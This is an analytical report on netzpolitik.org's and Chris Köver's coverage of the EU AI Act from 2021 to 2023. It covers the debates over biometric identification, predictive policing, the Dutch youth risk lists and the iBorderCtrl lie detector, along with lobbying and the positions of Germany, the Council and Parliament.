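# Chris Köver's reporting on the EU AI Act for netzpolitik.org, 2021–2024

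## Chris Köver, netzpolitik.org and the law proposed in April 2021

The AI Act (in German, KI-Verordnung) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Chris Köver, a journalist at the German news site netzpolitik.org, was one of several people there who covered the legislative process.

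Köver, born in 1979, came to technology reporting from cultural journalism. After studying in Lüneburg and Toronto and completing a traineeship at Zeit Online, Köver founded the feminist *Missy Magazine* with Stefanie Lohaus and Sonja Eismann in 2008. Köver has worked full time at netzpolitik.org since 2018. *Chris Köver*, a speaker profile from the Austrian conference European Forum Alpbach, gives the job title "Senior Editor Machine Learning" and lists Köver's subjects as machine learning, digital violence (abuse by technical means, such as stalking apps) and privacy violations against marginalised groups.

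Köver wrote less about AI in these years than this report's title suggests. One page of the site's author archive, *Alle Artikel von Chris Köver*, covers roughly October 2021 to March 2022 and has ten entries. Four concern Pegasus, the spyware made by the Israeli company NSO. Three of these are about Hungary, where the data protection authority had examined hundreds of cases and found every one lawful, and the fourth is about a first arrest in Mexico. Another entry covers a draft EU directive on violence against women, with rules on deepfakes, stalkerware and nude pictures shared without consent, and another covers the German Covid app and the anonymity its users stood to lose. Only one entry, a podcast, has the AI Act as its main subject. Migration comes up there too. In Fanta, Köver and Dinges, *Ambitionierter Aufschlag für die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2021), Köver pointed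 to research on lie detectors for the EU's borders as a sign of what was already under way in Europe. This record suggests that Köver read the AI Act first for what it would permit the police and border authorities to do.

Markus Beckedahl started netzpolitik.org as a blog in 2002 and led it until July 2022. Anna Biselli and Daniel Leisegang took over as joint editors-in-chief that August, while the AI Act was still under negotiation. A non-profit association owns the site, and reader donations pay for most of its work. Outside Germany, it is best known for a 2015 affair in which federal prosecutors investigated two of its journalists for treason after it published the domestic intelligence service's internal plans to expand surveillance of social networks. The prosecutors dropped the investigation within months.

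The site is openly committed to digital rights. European Press Prize's *Sebastian Meineck*, a short profile of one of its editors, calls it "a media outlet for digital civil rights", and its headlines on the AI Act reflect this. Its editors use "biometric mass surveillance", the campaigners' term for biometric systems that can capture everyone in a public space, in headlines as their own. In another headline, from December 2022, the site accused Germany's governing coalition of failing to protect fundamental rights. Both guests on the podcast of October 2021 worked for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations that was campaigning for a ban. The coverage is therefore a good guide to the objections to the law, but probably a poor one to the interior ministries' reasons for their positions.

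### How an EU law comes about

As a rule, only the Commission can propose an EU law. Its draft goes to the directly elected Parliament and to the Council, which each work out their own version. Negotiators from both then meet the Commission in closed talks, called the trilogue, to agree on a final text, and Parliament and the Council vote on it. For the AI Act, this took three years. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz menschenrechtlich einhegen*, by the German civil rights organisation Humanistische Union, Parliament presented its amendments in the summer of 2023 and the negotiators reached their compromise in early December. The public learns what happens in a trilogue largely through leaks. Henning published one on netzpolitik.org in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* (2023), a paper with the governments' demands. The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds authorities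 and companies in every member state without a national law to put it into effect.

### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission published its draft, the *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2021), on 21 April 2021. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission traced the plan to a promise by its president Ursula von der Leyen and to a white paper of February 2020 that aimed to promote the use of AI and contain its risks. It wanted AI systems on the European market to be safe and to respect fundamental rights. It also wanted legal certainty for investors and a single market without diverging national rules, and it promised to set only minimum requirements that would not unduly hold back the technology. It chose Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers rules on the internal market, as the main legal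 basis.

That choice explains much about the draft, which is built like product safety law. Under such law, a manufacturer that shows a machine or toy meets certain requirements may sell it anywhere in the Union. In *Die EU als Trendsetter weltweiter KI-Regulierung*, the lawyers Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann compared the draft's ambition to that of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. They considered the draft unique in the world as an attempt to regulate a new technology while it was still developing.

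The Commission sorted AI systems by risk. At the top stood four practices that it wanted to ban:

- manipulating people below the threshold of their awareness in ways likely to harm them
- exploiting the weaknesses of a group, owing to age or disability, to similar effect
- social scoring by public authorities, meaning the rating of people by their behaviour or character with unfair consequences for them
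- real-time remote biometric identification by the police in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions

The tier below these covered high-risk systems, which the law would permit on conditions. Some were safety components of products that EU law already covered, such as medical devices. An annex listed the others under eight areas, including education, employment, access to essential services, policing, and migration and border control. The Commission put predictive policing, the use of data to forecast who will commit crimes or where they will happen, in this tier and did not propose to ban it.

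The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the quality of the training data, document how the system worked, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The provider would also have to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system met all these requirements, before putting it on the market. For most systems in the annex, the provider would do this without an outside inspector. For chatbots and deepfakes, the draft required only transparency, so that people would know they were talking to a machine or looking at a manipulated image. The draft contained no new duties for other systems.

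Two features of this structure drew less attention than the bans. First, the Commission could later add uses to the high-risk annex, within the eight areas, but it could not add to the prohibitions. The security company Malwarebytes pointed to that gap in *Artificial Intelligence ban slammed for failing to address “vast abuse potential”* (2021), two days after the proposal was published. Second, the law would not cover AI components of the large EU databases for visas, asylum and police searches, run by the agency eu-LISA, if they came into service before the law had applied for a year, unless their design or purpose later changed significantly. Migrants and asylum seekers make up a large share of the people in those databases.

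### The ban on live facial recognition and its exceptions

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by face, gait or other bodily traits. Facial recognition software turns each face in a camera image into a string of numbers and compares it with the strings for faces in a database. If two strings are close enough, the software reports a match.

In real-time identification, this happens while the person is still in front of the camera. Police might use such a system at a railway station to check every passer-by against a list of wanted people. In retrospective identification, officers apply the same technique to existing recordings, such as footage of a demonstration last week, to search for a face or try to identify the people shown. The Commission counted short delays as real time so that nobody could get round the ban by waiting a few minutes.

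Only the real-time form came under the ban, and there the Commission made three exceptions. Police could use it:

- to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
- to find or identify suspects in offences from the list for the European arrest warrant, provided that the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years

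The third exception is wider than it looks, because the arrest warrant list has 32 categories, which include fraud, forgery and helping people to enter a country without permission, as well as murder and terrorism. As safeguards, police had to get approval from a court or an independent authority before each use, or afterwards only in urgent cases, and each use had to be limited in time and place. The FIREU Newsletter, a legal newsletter from the European University Viadrina, explains that each member state was also to decide in its own law whether to allow such uses fully, partly or not at all.

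The Commission gave its reasons in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. It acknowledged that live identification intrudes on the private life of a large part of the population, can create a feeling of constant surveillance and may keep people away from demonstrations. It proposed the ban for these reasons, but argued that in the three listed situations the public interest was substantial enough to outweigh the risks, as long as the use was strictly necessary. It also argued for treating live use more severely because a live match has immediate consequences and leaves little time to check or correct it.

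Campaigners had tried to prevent this outcome before the draft appeared. More than 50 organisations demanded a ban in an open letter of 1 April 2021, which the criminal law journal eucrim covered in *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire*. Some sixty members of Parliament made a similar demand after a draft leaked. EDRi responded to the official text with *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* (2021), whose full title adds that the proposal "does not resolve them". It objected that the ban had a long list of exceptions and covered only the police, leaving other authorities and private companies free to use the same systems. It also criticised the limit to real-time use, which left room for retrospective searches of the kind offered by Clearview AI, an American company with a vast collection of face pictures from the internet.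 EDRi still called the draft a small but significant step in the right direction. Amnesty International's *EUROPE* (2021) was also mixed, welcoming the ban on social scoring but calling for the "many loopholes" elsewhere to be closed.

EDRi was right about the scope of the ban, but its wording suggests that uses outside the ban were less regulated than they were. The GDPR already restricted what companies could do with biometric data, and the Commission left it untouched. Retrospective identification would have counted as high-risk and carried all the duties of that tier, plus a rule that nobody could act on a match until at least two people had confirmed it. But these duties concern the quality of a system and how carefully officers handle its results. They do not settle whether the police should be able to work out afterwards who attended a protest, and the objection holds on that question.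 The Commission's argument about time for checking does not resolve it, since a correct match can harm a demonstrator as much as a false one. The practice also already existed. An article that the site lists under *Remote Biometric Identification* puts the number of people in the face database of Germany's federal criminal police at almost 5.4 million.

### Who wrote what

Much of the site's later reporting focused on this distinction between live and retrospective use. The table lists its main articles and podcasts on the law, including some from its topic page *Schlagwort: Künstliche Intelligenz*. Some dates are approximate and based on the events that the articles report. A dash means that the author is not established, and such articles are not counted as Köver's or anyone else's.

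| Date | Subject | Byline |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Parliament's vote against biometric mass surveillance | – |
| October 2021 | Podcast on the same resolution | Alexander Fanta, Chris Köver, Serafin Dinges |
| November 2021 | Digital policy in the German coalition agreement | Chris Köver, apparently with colleagues |
| Early 2022 | The AI Act compared with a US bill on algorithms | – |
| Early 2022 | Germany's call for a public register of AI used by authorities | – |
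| December 2022 | The Council's position | – |
| Winter 2022–23 | Germany's support in the Council for more facial recognition | – |
| January 2023 | Position paper of the Social Democrats in the Bundestag | – |
| December 2023 | Leaked demands of the governments in the trilogue | Maximilian Henning |
| Winter 2023–24 | Late changes to the rules on biometrics | – |
| March 2024 | Open letter calling for a German ban | – |

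No article by Köver on the proposal itself can be found from spring 2021, though one may well exist. The earliest contribution that certainly carries Köver's name is an October 2021 podcast, which Köver and Alexander Fanta recorded a few weeks after Parliament voted on police use of AI.

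## The October 2021 podcast on police use of AI, discrimination and lobbying

The podcast, NPP 239, is mostly an interview in English. Köver and Fanta, then the site's Brussels correspondent, spoke to Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska, EDRi's experts on artificial intelligence and biometric surveillance. Serafin Dinges produced the episode and linked the excerpts in German. No police force, ministry or company took part.

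A European Parliament vote on 6 October 2021 prompted the episode. Parliament adopted *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police*, a non-binding resolution, by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. Dinges told listeners that the vote concerned "the so-called AI Act", which confused the resolution with the Act. Parliament did not settle its position on the Act until June 2023.

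In the resolution, Parliament

- opposed police use of AI to predict which individuals or groups are likely to commit crimes
- called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces
- called for a permanent ban on automated recognition of gait, voice and other bodily or behavioural signals in such spaces
- wanted a moratorium on facial recognition for identifying people, except victims of crime
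- wanted to bar the police from private face databases such as Clearview AI's
- demanded an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before any police force or court puts an AI system into use

Fanta said that Parliament had backed only a moratorium on facial recognition some months earlier and was now moving towards rejecting the technology outright. The text is less clear-cut, since it still contains the moratorium alongside the ban on mass surveillance. Parliament did not define where mass surveillance begins. A camera that checks every passer-by to find one wanted person might or might not count, and the Commission's exceptions concerned exactly such searches.

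Rogal (2021) reported in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* that the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, voted against the resolution with only seven exceptions, while the Social Democrats, liberals and Greens voted for it. The call for a biometric ban had broader support than the resolution as a whole. An attempt to delete it failed by 403 votes to 259, according to a count that Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member, gave Biometric Update for *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban*.

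Chander called the vote a litmus test of where Parliament stood on privacy, discrimination and free expression in AI. Parliament's earlier reports on AI had been general, she said, and much of the debate had been about consumers, who may know that a system is in use and have some say over it. People have much less control over which systems the police use on them. But the test was easy to pass, because the vote was non-binding and no government had to agree to the result.

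Köver then pointed out that biometric surveillance is more than facial recognition. Jakubowska agreed, and spoke of systems that recognise people by the way they walk, drones over demonstrations, and "smart" systems in parks, shopping centres and schools. The police could get round a ban that covers only faces by switching to another trait. Parliament was stricter about gait and voice than about faces.

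### Predictive policing

Chander opposed predictive policing partly because of the data it uses. Police records show the offences that officers noticed or that people reported, and officers notice more where they patrol more. Software trained on these records rates the same areas as risky, so police patrol them again and produce new records that seem to confirm the forecast. This affects poor neighbourhoods and those where many migrants live. Chander added that such systems target burglaries and street fights rather than the financial crimes of the rich. The European Parliament made much the same argument about data in its resolution.

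PredPol, which Chander named as one of the most famous American companies in the field, disputed this. Brian MacDonald, chief executive of the company, which had by then renamed itself Geolitica, told the Taipei Times (2021) that it did not predict anything but assessed the risk of places from past crime patterns. He argued that open data and algorithms that outsiders can audit will always be better than an officer's intuition. Auditing the calculation does not correct the records that go into it, although he has a point about intuition, which nobody can audit and which may well send officers to the same streets.

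Chander also objected to the role of private companies, because a firm that chooses the data and designs the algorithm makes decisions about public order that citizens can hardly challenge democratically.

Police in New York City and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told visiting members of the European Parliament in 2020 that they had phased out their predictive policing programmes because these were ineffective and discriminatory. Parliament credited the return to community policing with a fall in crime, without offering evidence. In the same paragraph, it warned that predictive policing cannot establish causes.

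### Dutch risk scores for young people

Chander's main example came from the Netherlands. She said authorities there had rated young people's risk of becoming criminals by their school absences, whether they lived with a single mother and whether their area had a high crime rate. The police had then profiled children as young as 14, in some cases many times a week. The tool appears in the transcript as "the broken system", but she probably meant ProKid, a series of risk assessment tools that the Dutch police developed.

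Her account conflates a piece of software with a list of names that Amsterdam compiled mostly without it. The list, the Top400, covered people aged 12 to 23 who the city feared would turn to serious crime. A related list, the Top600, covered established offenders. Each person on the Top400 had a coordinator who brought together police, schools and youth services for at least two years. In *Top400* (2022), a report for the Dutch Public Interest Litigation Project (PILP), Fieke Jansen reconstructed the scheme from more than 4,000 pages of official documents.

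Under the 2021 criteria, the city could list a young person if the police had arrested them on suspicion of a serious offence, such as robbery, and they met three of seven further conditions. These included frequent absence from school, three changes of primary school and involvement in domestic violence, even as a victim or witness. The ProKid+ software contributed to the list only once, in July 2016, when it helped select 125 young people. It estimated the chance that someone aged 12 to 18 would commit a robbery, using police records on that person, incidents at their home address and their fellow suspects.

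School absence did count, but in the city's checklist and not in ProKid+. Single motherhood is in neither set of criteria that PILP published. Chander was right on the larger point that the city used information about schooling and family trouble to place young people in a crime prevention programme with the police as a partner. One coordinator reported that officers constantly asked a boy on the list for his identity papers. Damien Sardjoe, whom the police put on the Top600 at 14 after arrests for two street robberies, told the Taipei Times that officers raided his home whenever there was a crime in the area. When the reporters asked for a response, the police referred them to the city, and the city said the police were responsible.

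Amsterdam's mayor, Femke Halsema, gave a full reply a year later in the City of Amsterdam's *Recente media-aandacht voor de Top400-aanpak* (2022). She wrote that everyone on the list had at least two arrests, one of them for a serious offence, and that 88 percent of those on the 2022 list had already been under a court-imposed measure when they were added. The criteria did not include ethnicity, nationality or postcode. Staff had checked every ProKid+ selection by hand, and the city had dropped the tool because families found its weighting of risks hard to follow.

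We can infer little from the 88 percent about the 125 people of 2016, for whom a single arrest was enough. Halsema also wrote that the city had explained to parents at the time why their children were on the list. But PILP found an internal briefing with instructions for staff not to mention ProKid or the likelihood of an offence in those conversations. Without that information, parents could hardly contest the prediction.

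The evidence on discrimination is incomplete. Young people on the list came disproportionately from poorer districts with many migrants. Leaving ethnicity out of the criteria does not prevent this if the police watch those districts more closely, but differences in serious crime could also produce the same pattern. The documents contain no figures on the ethnicity of those on the list.

The Dutch justice minister wrote in her answers to members of parliament that ProKid+ was not AI because it did not learn by itself (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2022). The Commission's 2021 draft also counted statistical methods as AI, so the law might still have covered the tool. For the checklist, analysts count arrests, school reports and the like, then compare the results to see who meets every condition, according to *Person-centred approach* in Amsterdam's Algorithm Register.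 A law on AI would probably not cover this process, although the checklist accounts for most of what Chander objected to.

The critics won some changes. According to Bits of Freedom's *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026), the city agreed to stop having street coaches covertly observe young people and to limit what schools pass on. Halsema refused a settlement because she saw nothing unlawful in the scheme, and the campaigners decided against a lawsuit they now expected to lose. Gemeente Amstelveen's *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025) announced the region's plan to replace both lists with a new approach from 2026. In August 2023, the Dutch police stopped using another algorithm, which predicted who would become violent, according to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023). But they had also begun work on a successor to ProKid+. Evers's *Calculating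 children* describes the successor as a system that estimates the risk of further offences whenever anyone under 23 enters a police database.

### The iBorderCtrl lie detector

Köver also asked about research on lie detectors for use at the EU's borders. The EU funded the project, iBorderCtrl, under its research programme Horizon 2020. Before a trip, travellers would answer an automated interviewer's questions in front of a webcam while software analysed 38 "microgestures" for signs of lying. The European Parliament noted tests in Hungary, Latvia and Greece and expressed "strong concern".

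Jakubowska said that the method had no scientific basis, and that American research had found that common software of this kind rates the faces of racialised people as angrier than those of white people. She argued that even a working lie detector would be wrong at a border, because travellers must be able to understand and contest officials' decisions about them. She also complained about the project's secrecy, and mentioned that Breyer had gone to court because the public could learn almost nothing about it.

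Jakubowska's first objection is stronger than the wording of Parliament's resolution, which described the scientific validity of software that reads emotions as "contested". Neither she nor Parliament cited test results for iBorderCtrl itself, and the research on angry faces concerned other programs. Her argument about fair procedure does not depend on such evidence and is harder to answer.

Screening of this kind can also produce mostly false alarms, even with fairly accurate software. If 100 of 100,000 travellers are lying and the software judges 95 percent of both liars and honest people correctly, it catches 95 liars and accuses 4,995 honest travellers, so about 98 percent of its alarms are false. *Europäisches Parlament stimmt für Verbot biometrischer Massenüberwachung* (2021), a press release from Breyer's group, Greens/EFA, gave facial surveillance an error rate of up to 99 percent.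 That figure may likewise be the share of alarms that are false, which would not mean that the software gets 99 faces in 100 wrong.

Köver considered iBorderCtrl a good example because so many of the dystopian cases in the debate came from the United States, while this one showed what was already happening in the EU. Jakubowska agreed and added German and Dutch cases. In one, she said, surveillance systems in Germany had identified people by their faces as they went in and out of gay bars, but she did not name a city or an operator. iBorderCtrl supports a narrower conclusion than Köver's. As a trial, it shows what the EU was prepared to fund, but not that border guards were using lie detectors in their daily work. Parliament asked the Commission to stop funding research likely to lead to mass surveillance.

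### Who has to prove what

Jakubowska praised the resolution for putting the burden of proof back on those who want to use such a system. In her view, they have to show beforehand that it will not harm people or unduly restrict their rights, and if they cannot, legislators should ban it. Industry and some members of Parliament wanted to try the technology first and deal with the consequences later.

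The European Parliament called for a moratorium only on facial recognition. It wanted this to last until the results were free of bias, the law provided strict safeguards and there was empirical evidence that the technology was necessary and proportionate. For other police systems, it asked for precaution and a prior assessment of the risks. An authority can still use a system after such an assessment finds risks.

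Ylva Johansson, the EU's home affairs commissioner, defended police use of AI in the debate before the vote. According to Rogal, she pointed to the quick arrest of the suspected killers of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries, which she credited to digital technology, and said that the EU could protect both fundamental rights and lives. Tom Vandenkendelaere of the EPP warned against throwing out the baby with the bathwater. Delay does harm if a tool helps to catch murderers, and Jakubowska did not address this in the interview. But one quick arrest does not show that police should scan crowds or score teenagers, and Jakubowska's rule would still allow a tool if its users could justify it.

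### What industry wanted from the AI Act

Fanta asked whether industry had influenced the Commission's draft. Chander answered that the Commission had held an ordinary public consultation, open to citizens, academics and campaigners as well as companies. But she said big technology companies had far more money and better access to officials, and she saw their influence above all in how people talked about the law. She said politicians kept insisting that it must not hold back innovation, or Europe would lose to China. As a result, the EU institutions promised both to protect fundamental rights and not to limit innovation in any way, which Chander thought was not always possible. She described facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing and emotion recognition as "red lines that you cannot innovate out of".

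She referred to research by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels. Together with the German organisation LobbyControl, it had counted 612 companies and associations that lobbied on EU digital policy. They spent over €97 million a year, more than any other sector. Ten companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Huawei, accounted for almost a third of this spending, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobby network* (2021).

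These figures support Chander's point about money. They are weaker evidence for her point about access, because the meetings counted were about the Digital Services package, the EU's new rules for online platforms. Senior Commission officials held 271 meetings on that package, three quarters of them with industry lobbyists. Chander said she did not think the AI Act was an exception, which is plausible, but these figures do not show it.

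Corporate Europe Observatory also found the arguments about innovation and China in the companies' lobbying. Officials used the same words but did not necessarily get them from lobbyists, since the Commission had wanted to promote AI from the start. Her account describes an imbalance in resources well but only partly explains why the draft looked as it did.

The imbalance has grown since. The same two organisations put the industry's spending at €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, the latter more than 50% above the 2021 figure, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The ten biggest spenders accounted for €49 million, up from €40 million two years earlier, Euronews (2025) reported. The number of full-time lobbyists rose from 699 to 890 over the same two years, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying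 as EU considers easing digital rules*. There is now also evidence about AI in particular. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that it was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025.

The organisations' 2026 ranking gives a lower figure of €73 million for the sector, but it covers only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year, according to The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025*. The lower figure therefore does not mean that spending fell.

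Fanta also asked whether some member states were pushing innovation at the expense of human rights. Jakubowska thought so, and said that industry influence was in some ways even stronger in the national capitals and harder for campaigners in Brussels to see. She gave the Commission credit for attempting something very difficult, but thought that rules modelled on consumer product safety did not suit a technology that can change whole societies. She also thought that parts of the draft might weaken existing protections. Fanta finally asked whether journalists could do more to follow how the EU makes its laws. Jakubowska said that journalists, campaigners and the institutions themselves could all do more, because many people did not know that the EU had separate institutions.

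## German promises and the positions of Council and Parliament, November 2021 to June 2023

In November 2021, a few weeks after the podcast, the SPD, Greens and FDP presented the coalition agreement for Germany's next government, known as the Ampel ("traffic light") after the parties' colours. netzpolitik.org read the 177-page agreement and summarised its plans for digital policy, data protection and civil rights in *Das plant die Ampel in der Netzpolitik*, which is listed in *Alle Artikel von Chris Köver*. The same archive includes an analysis of the new coalition paper for the city-state of Berlin, in which the site objected to more police video surveillance but acknowledged that the planned expansion was moderate.

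The federal agreement had two passages on biometrics. In the one on the AI Act, the parties wrote that EU law must rule out biometric recognition in public spaces and automated scoring of people by the state. They named no exceptions and did not distinguish between live and retrospective use. In the other, which the German technology site Basic Thinking later quoted, they rejected blanket video surveillance and biometric capture "for surveillance purposes", and promised to guarantee a right to anonymity in public spaces and on the internet. The passage on the AI Act goes further because it also covers biometric recognition that is not obviously surveillance, such as a detective running a suspect's picture through old footage. The government later based its defence on this difference.

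Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer called the promise "great support for an EU-wide ban", according to Biometric Update's *Incoming German gov backs EU ban on AI public facial recognition*. Belgium and Slovakia had already declared their support, and Germany seemed likely to lead other countries to do the same.

### What Berlin asked for in 2022

The previous German government had made no statement on the Commission's draft because of the 2021 election, the new government told the opposition CDU/CSU (Bundesregierung, 2022). Under the new government, the economy and justice ministries jointly led the work on the draft, and the digital ministry represented Germany in the Council.

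In March 2022, Christian Meyer-Seitz, a senior official in the justice ministry, told the Bundestag's digital committee that Germany would not use AI for remote biometric identification, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022). This was already less than the coalition had promised, because a national decision protects people only in Germany and a later majority in the Bundestag can reverse it.

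The German government wanted more transparency than the Commission. Its statement on the AI Act called for an EU-wide database in which public bodies would disclose the AI systems they use, according to an article on netzpolitik.org. The Commission had planned a database in which providers of high-risk systems would register their products. People could learn from such an entry that a product exists, but not that the police in their own city use it. Under the German proposal, parents in Amsterdam could at least have found out that the city's youth programme had drawn on ProKid+, provided that the tool counted as AI.

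Germany was also among the governments that wanted to remove the authorities' use of AI from the regulation and cover it in a separate law, according to *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* (2023). AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, objected that the thresholds should be especially high in policing, migration and asylum, where people can hardly defend themselves. A separate law would not necessarily have been weaker, and Jakubowska had complained in the podcast that rules modelled on product safety did not suit AI. But nobody had drafted a separate law, so the authorities would have had no new duties until someone did.

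In September 2022, the government assured the CDU/CSU that the coalition agreement determined its position, and quoted the passage on the AI Act. It declined to say what it was demanding on biometrics, because the ministries were still working out their comments on the latest draft.

On 8 November, 24 organisations called on the government to keep its promise in an open letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric Surveillance in Publicly Accessible Spaces* (2022). In the German version, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum* (2022), they warned that a ban would protect fundamental rights only if it was not full of loopholes. In comments to the other governments dated the same day, Germany supported a ban on live identification but insisted that EU law must not rule out retrospective identification, for instance when investigators evaluate evidence.

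### The Council's position of December 2022

On 6 December 2022, the Council unanimously adopted its "general approach", the governments' joint position for the negotiations with Parliament. It kept the ban on live identification by the police, with exceptions where such use was strictly necessary for listed purposes. It also loosened several of the safeguards around the ban. The Bundesregierung (2023) went through many of these changes in August 2023, in answers to the Left party (Die Linke):

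- EU or national law could waive the Commission's rule that two people must confirm a match, where the rule was disproportionate. The Left party understood the waiver to cover policing, migration, border control and asylum.
- Security authorities got an exception from the rules on registration, which took much of the value out of Germany's idea of a public register.
- The law would apply only three years after it came into force.

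The Council kept the Commission's definition of a publicly accessible space as a physical place, so the ban would still not apply to searches for faces on the internet. But Pingen (2023) reports in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Council narrowed the definition of AI to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches. A tool like ProKid+ would have been more likely to fall outside the law under this definition than under the Commission's.

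netzpolitik.org blamed the German coalition in an article that it lists under *Schlagwort*, and wrote that the Council would largely allow automated identification such as facial recognition. This is accurate for retrospective searches. For live ones it goes too far, since these remained illegal outside the exceptions and each country still had to authorise them. AlgorithmWatch likewise accused the German government of accepting "lavish exemptions for security agencies" in an article listed under AlgorithmWatch's *#germany*.

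### The charge of a broken promise

In January 2023, Digitalcourage, a civil rights organisation from Bielefeld, published the German comments of 8 November and accused the government of breaking the coalition agreement. At the time, after New Year's Eve in Berlin, the police were comparing pictures and videos of unknown suspects with police databases. The federal criminal police's collection then held the faces of 3.6 million people.

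The government told the Left party that August that its position did not depart from the agreement, because the coalition had rejected biometric capture "for surveillance purposes". Germany had asked only that EU law not exclude retrospective identification. Any use by the German state would still need a legal basis that complied with the constitution.

This defence holds for only one of the two passages in the agreement. In the other, the parties had promised to exclude biometric recognition in public spaces "under European law", but the government told its partners not to exclude it for recordings. The government had quoted that promise to the CDU/CSU a year earlier as the basis of its position, but in 2023 it cited only the narrower passage.

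Germany had said it wanted a full ban on live identification, yet in the Council it approved a text with exceptions for the police, adding a statement that the text could still improve. Voting against would probably not have stopped the text, because the Council can adopt such positions by a qualified majority, and a government that votes yes may have more say later. But when the Left party asked whether the German government supported the clause that let each country permit live identification, the government gave no direct answer.

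On other points, Germany was stricter than most of the Council. It wanted to ban software that replaces judges in assessing whether someone will commit or repeat a crime, and to stop authorities from using lie detectors and emotion recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act, biometrics use*. It also lobbied for a ban on AI that monitors employees' performance. *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* describes a further German demand on the scoring of debtors and social housing applicants. The demand on lie detectors would have ruled out border use of systems like iBorderCtrl, which Köver had raised in the podcast.

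netzpolitik.org reported on Germany's support for more facial recognition that winter, but no article with Köver's byline can be found on the register, the Council's position, the January charge or Parliament's vote in June.

### Parliament's position of June 2023

By January 2023, MEPs had reportedly drafted some 3,000 amendments, and a majority for a ban on facial recognition without exceptions was forming. On 14 June, Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It also contained rules for foundation models. On biometrics, it had five bans, which EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) sets out. Parliament wanted to prohibit

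- all live remote biometric identification in public spaces, by anyone
- retrospective identification, except by police with a judge's authorisation
- systems that sort people by skin colour, gender or other sensitive characteristics on the basis of biometric data
- emotion recognition by police, border authorities, employers and educational institutions
- the scraping of pictures to build or expand face databases, as Clearview AI had done

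Any other biometric identification, categorisation or emotion recognition would count as high-risk. Parliament also wanted to ban predictive policing based on profiling people. That ban would probably have covered software that scores teenagers, but not forecasts about places alone, such as those PredPol sold.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
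| Real-time identification in public | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Ban for police, with wider exceptions | Ban for everyone, without exceptions |
| Retrospective identification | High-risk, with a check by two people | High-risk, with a check that the law can waive | Ban, except for police with a judge's authorisation |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | No ban | Ban in policing, border control, work and education |
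| Predictive policing | High-risk | High-risk where it assesses individuals | Ban where it relies on profiling |

Parliament voted separately on several of the biometric bans, and they passed by margins of 38 to 94 votes, much smaller than the margin in the final vote. The centre-right EPP had agreed to the package in committee, but at the last minute it tried to remove or weaken the ban on facial recognition in public. EDRi mentions press reports that the EPP wanted to appeal to conservative voters before the 2024 European elections.

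Attempts to make the text stricter failed too. MEPs rejected a ban on automated behavioural surveillance by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023). EDRi gives the margin as 27 votes, not 29. Such software searches camera images for conspicuous behaviour without needing to identify people. France was planning to use it at the 2024 Olympic Games in Paris. In its October 2021 resolution, Parliament had called for a ban on the automated recognition of behavioural signals in public spaces. It therefore asked for less on this point when it voted on the AI Act itself, although it had moved from a moratorium on facial recognition to a complete ban on live use.

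Migrants gained least from Parliament's position. It did not ban discriminatory AI profiling of people on the move to judge whether they pose a threat, or AI systems that help authorities push people back illegally at the border. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, argued that the existing bans also protected migrants. The ban on emotion recognition did, since it expressly covered border authorities, but no such ban applied to risk profiles in asylum and border procedures. The large EU databases remained mostly outside the law unless they had an AI component, so EDRi continued to campaign separately on Eurodac, the EU's asylum database, and on the Prüm II rules for exchanging police data.

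In Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023), Chander and Jakubowska, Köver's guests from 2021, called Parliament's position "in many ways a win for fundamental rights" but accused Parliament of reinforcing a "panopticon at the EU's borders". They also regretted that MEPs had refused to let public-interest organisations bring complaints. The position would give people a right to an explanation only of decisions by high-risk systems. EDRi was disappointed that police could still search recordings, and considered it incoherent to ban emotion recognition as pseudo-science in some sectors but allow it in the rest.

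AlgorithmWatch reached much the same verdict. In *EU Parliament vote on AI Act*, Aszódi praised MEPs for going much further than the Commission and the Council, but criticised the gaps concerning migrants and complaints. The organisation especially welcomed the requirement that authorities register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database and publish an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Parliament had adopted something close to what the German government had asked for in early 2022.

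### The dispute over police exceptions

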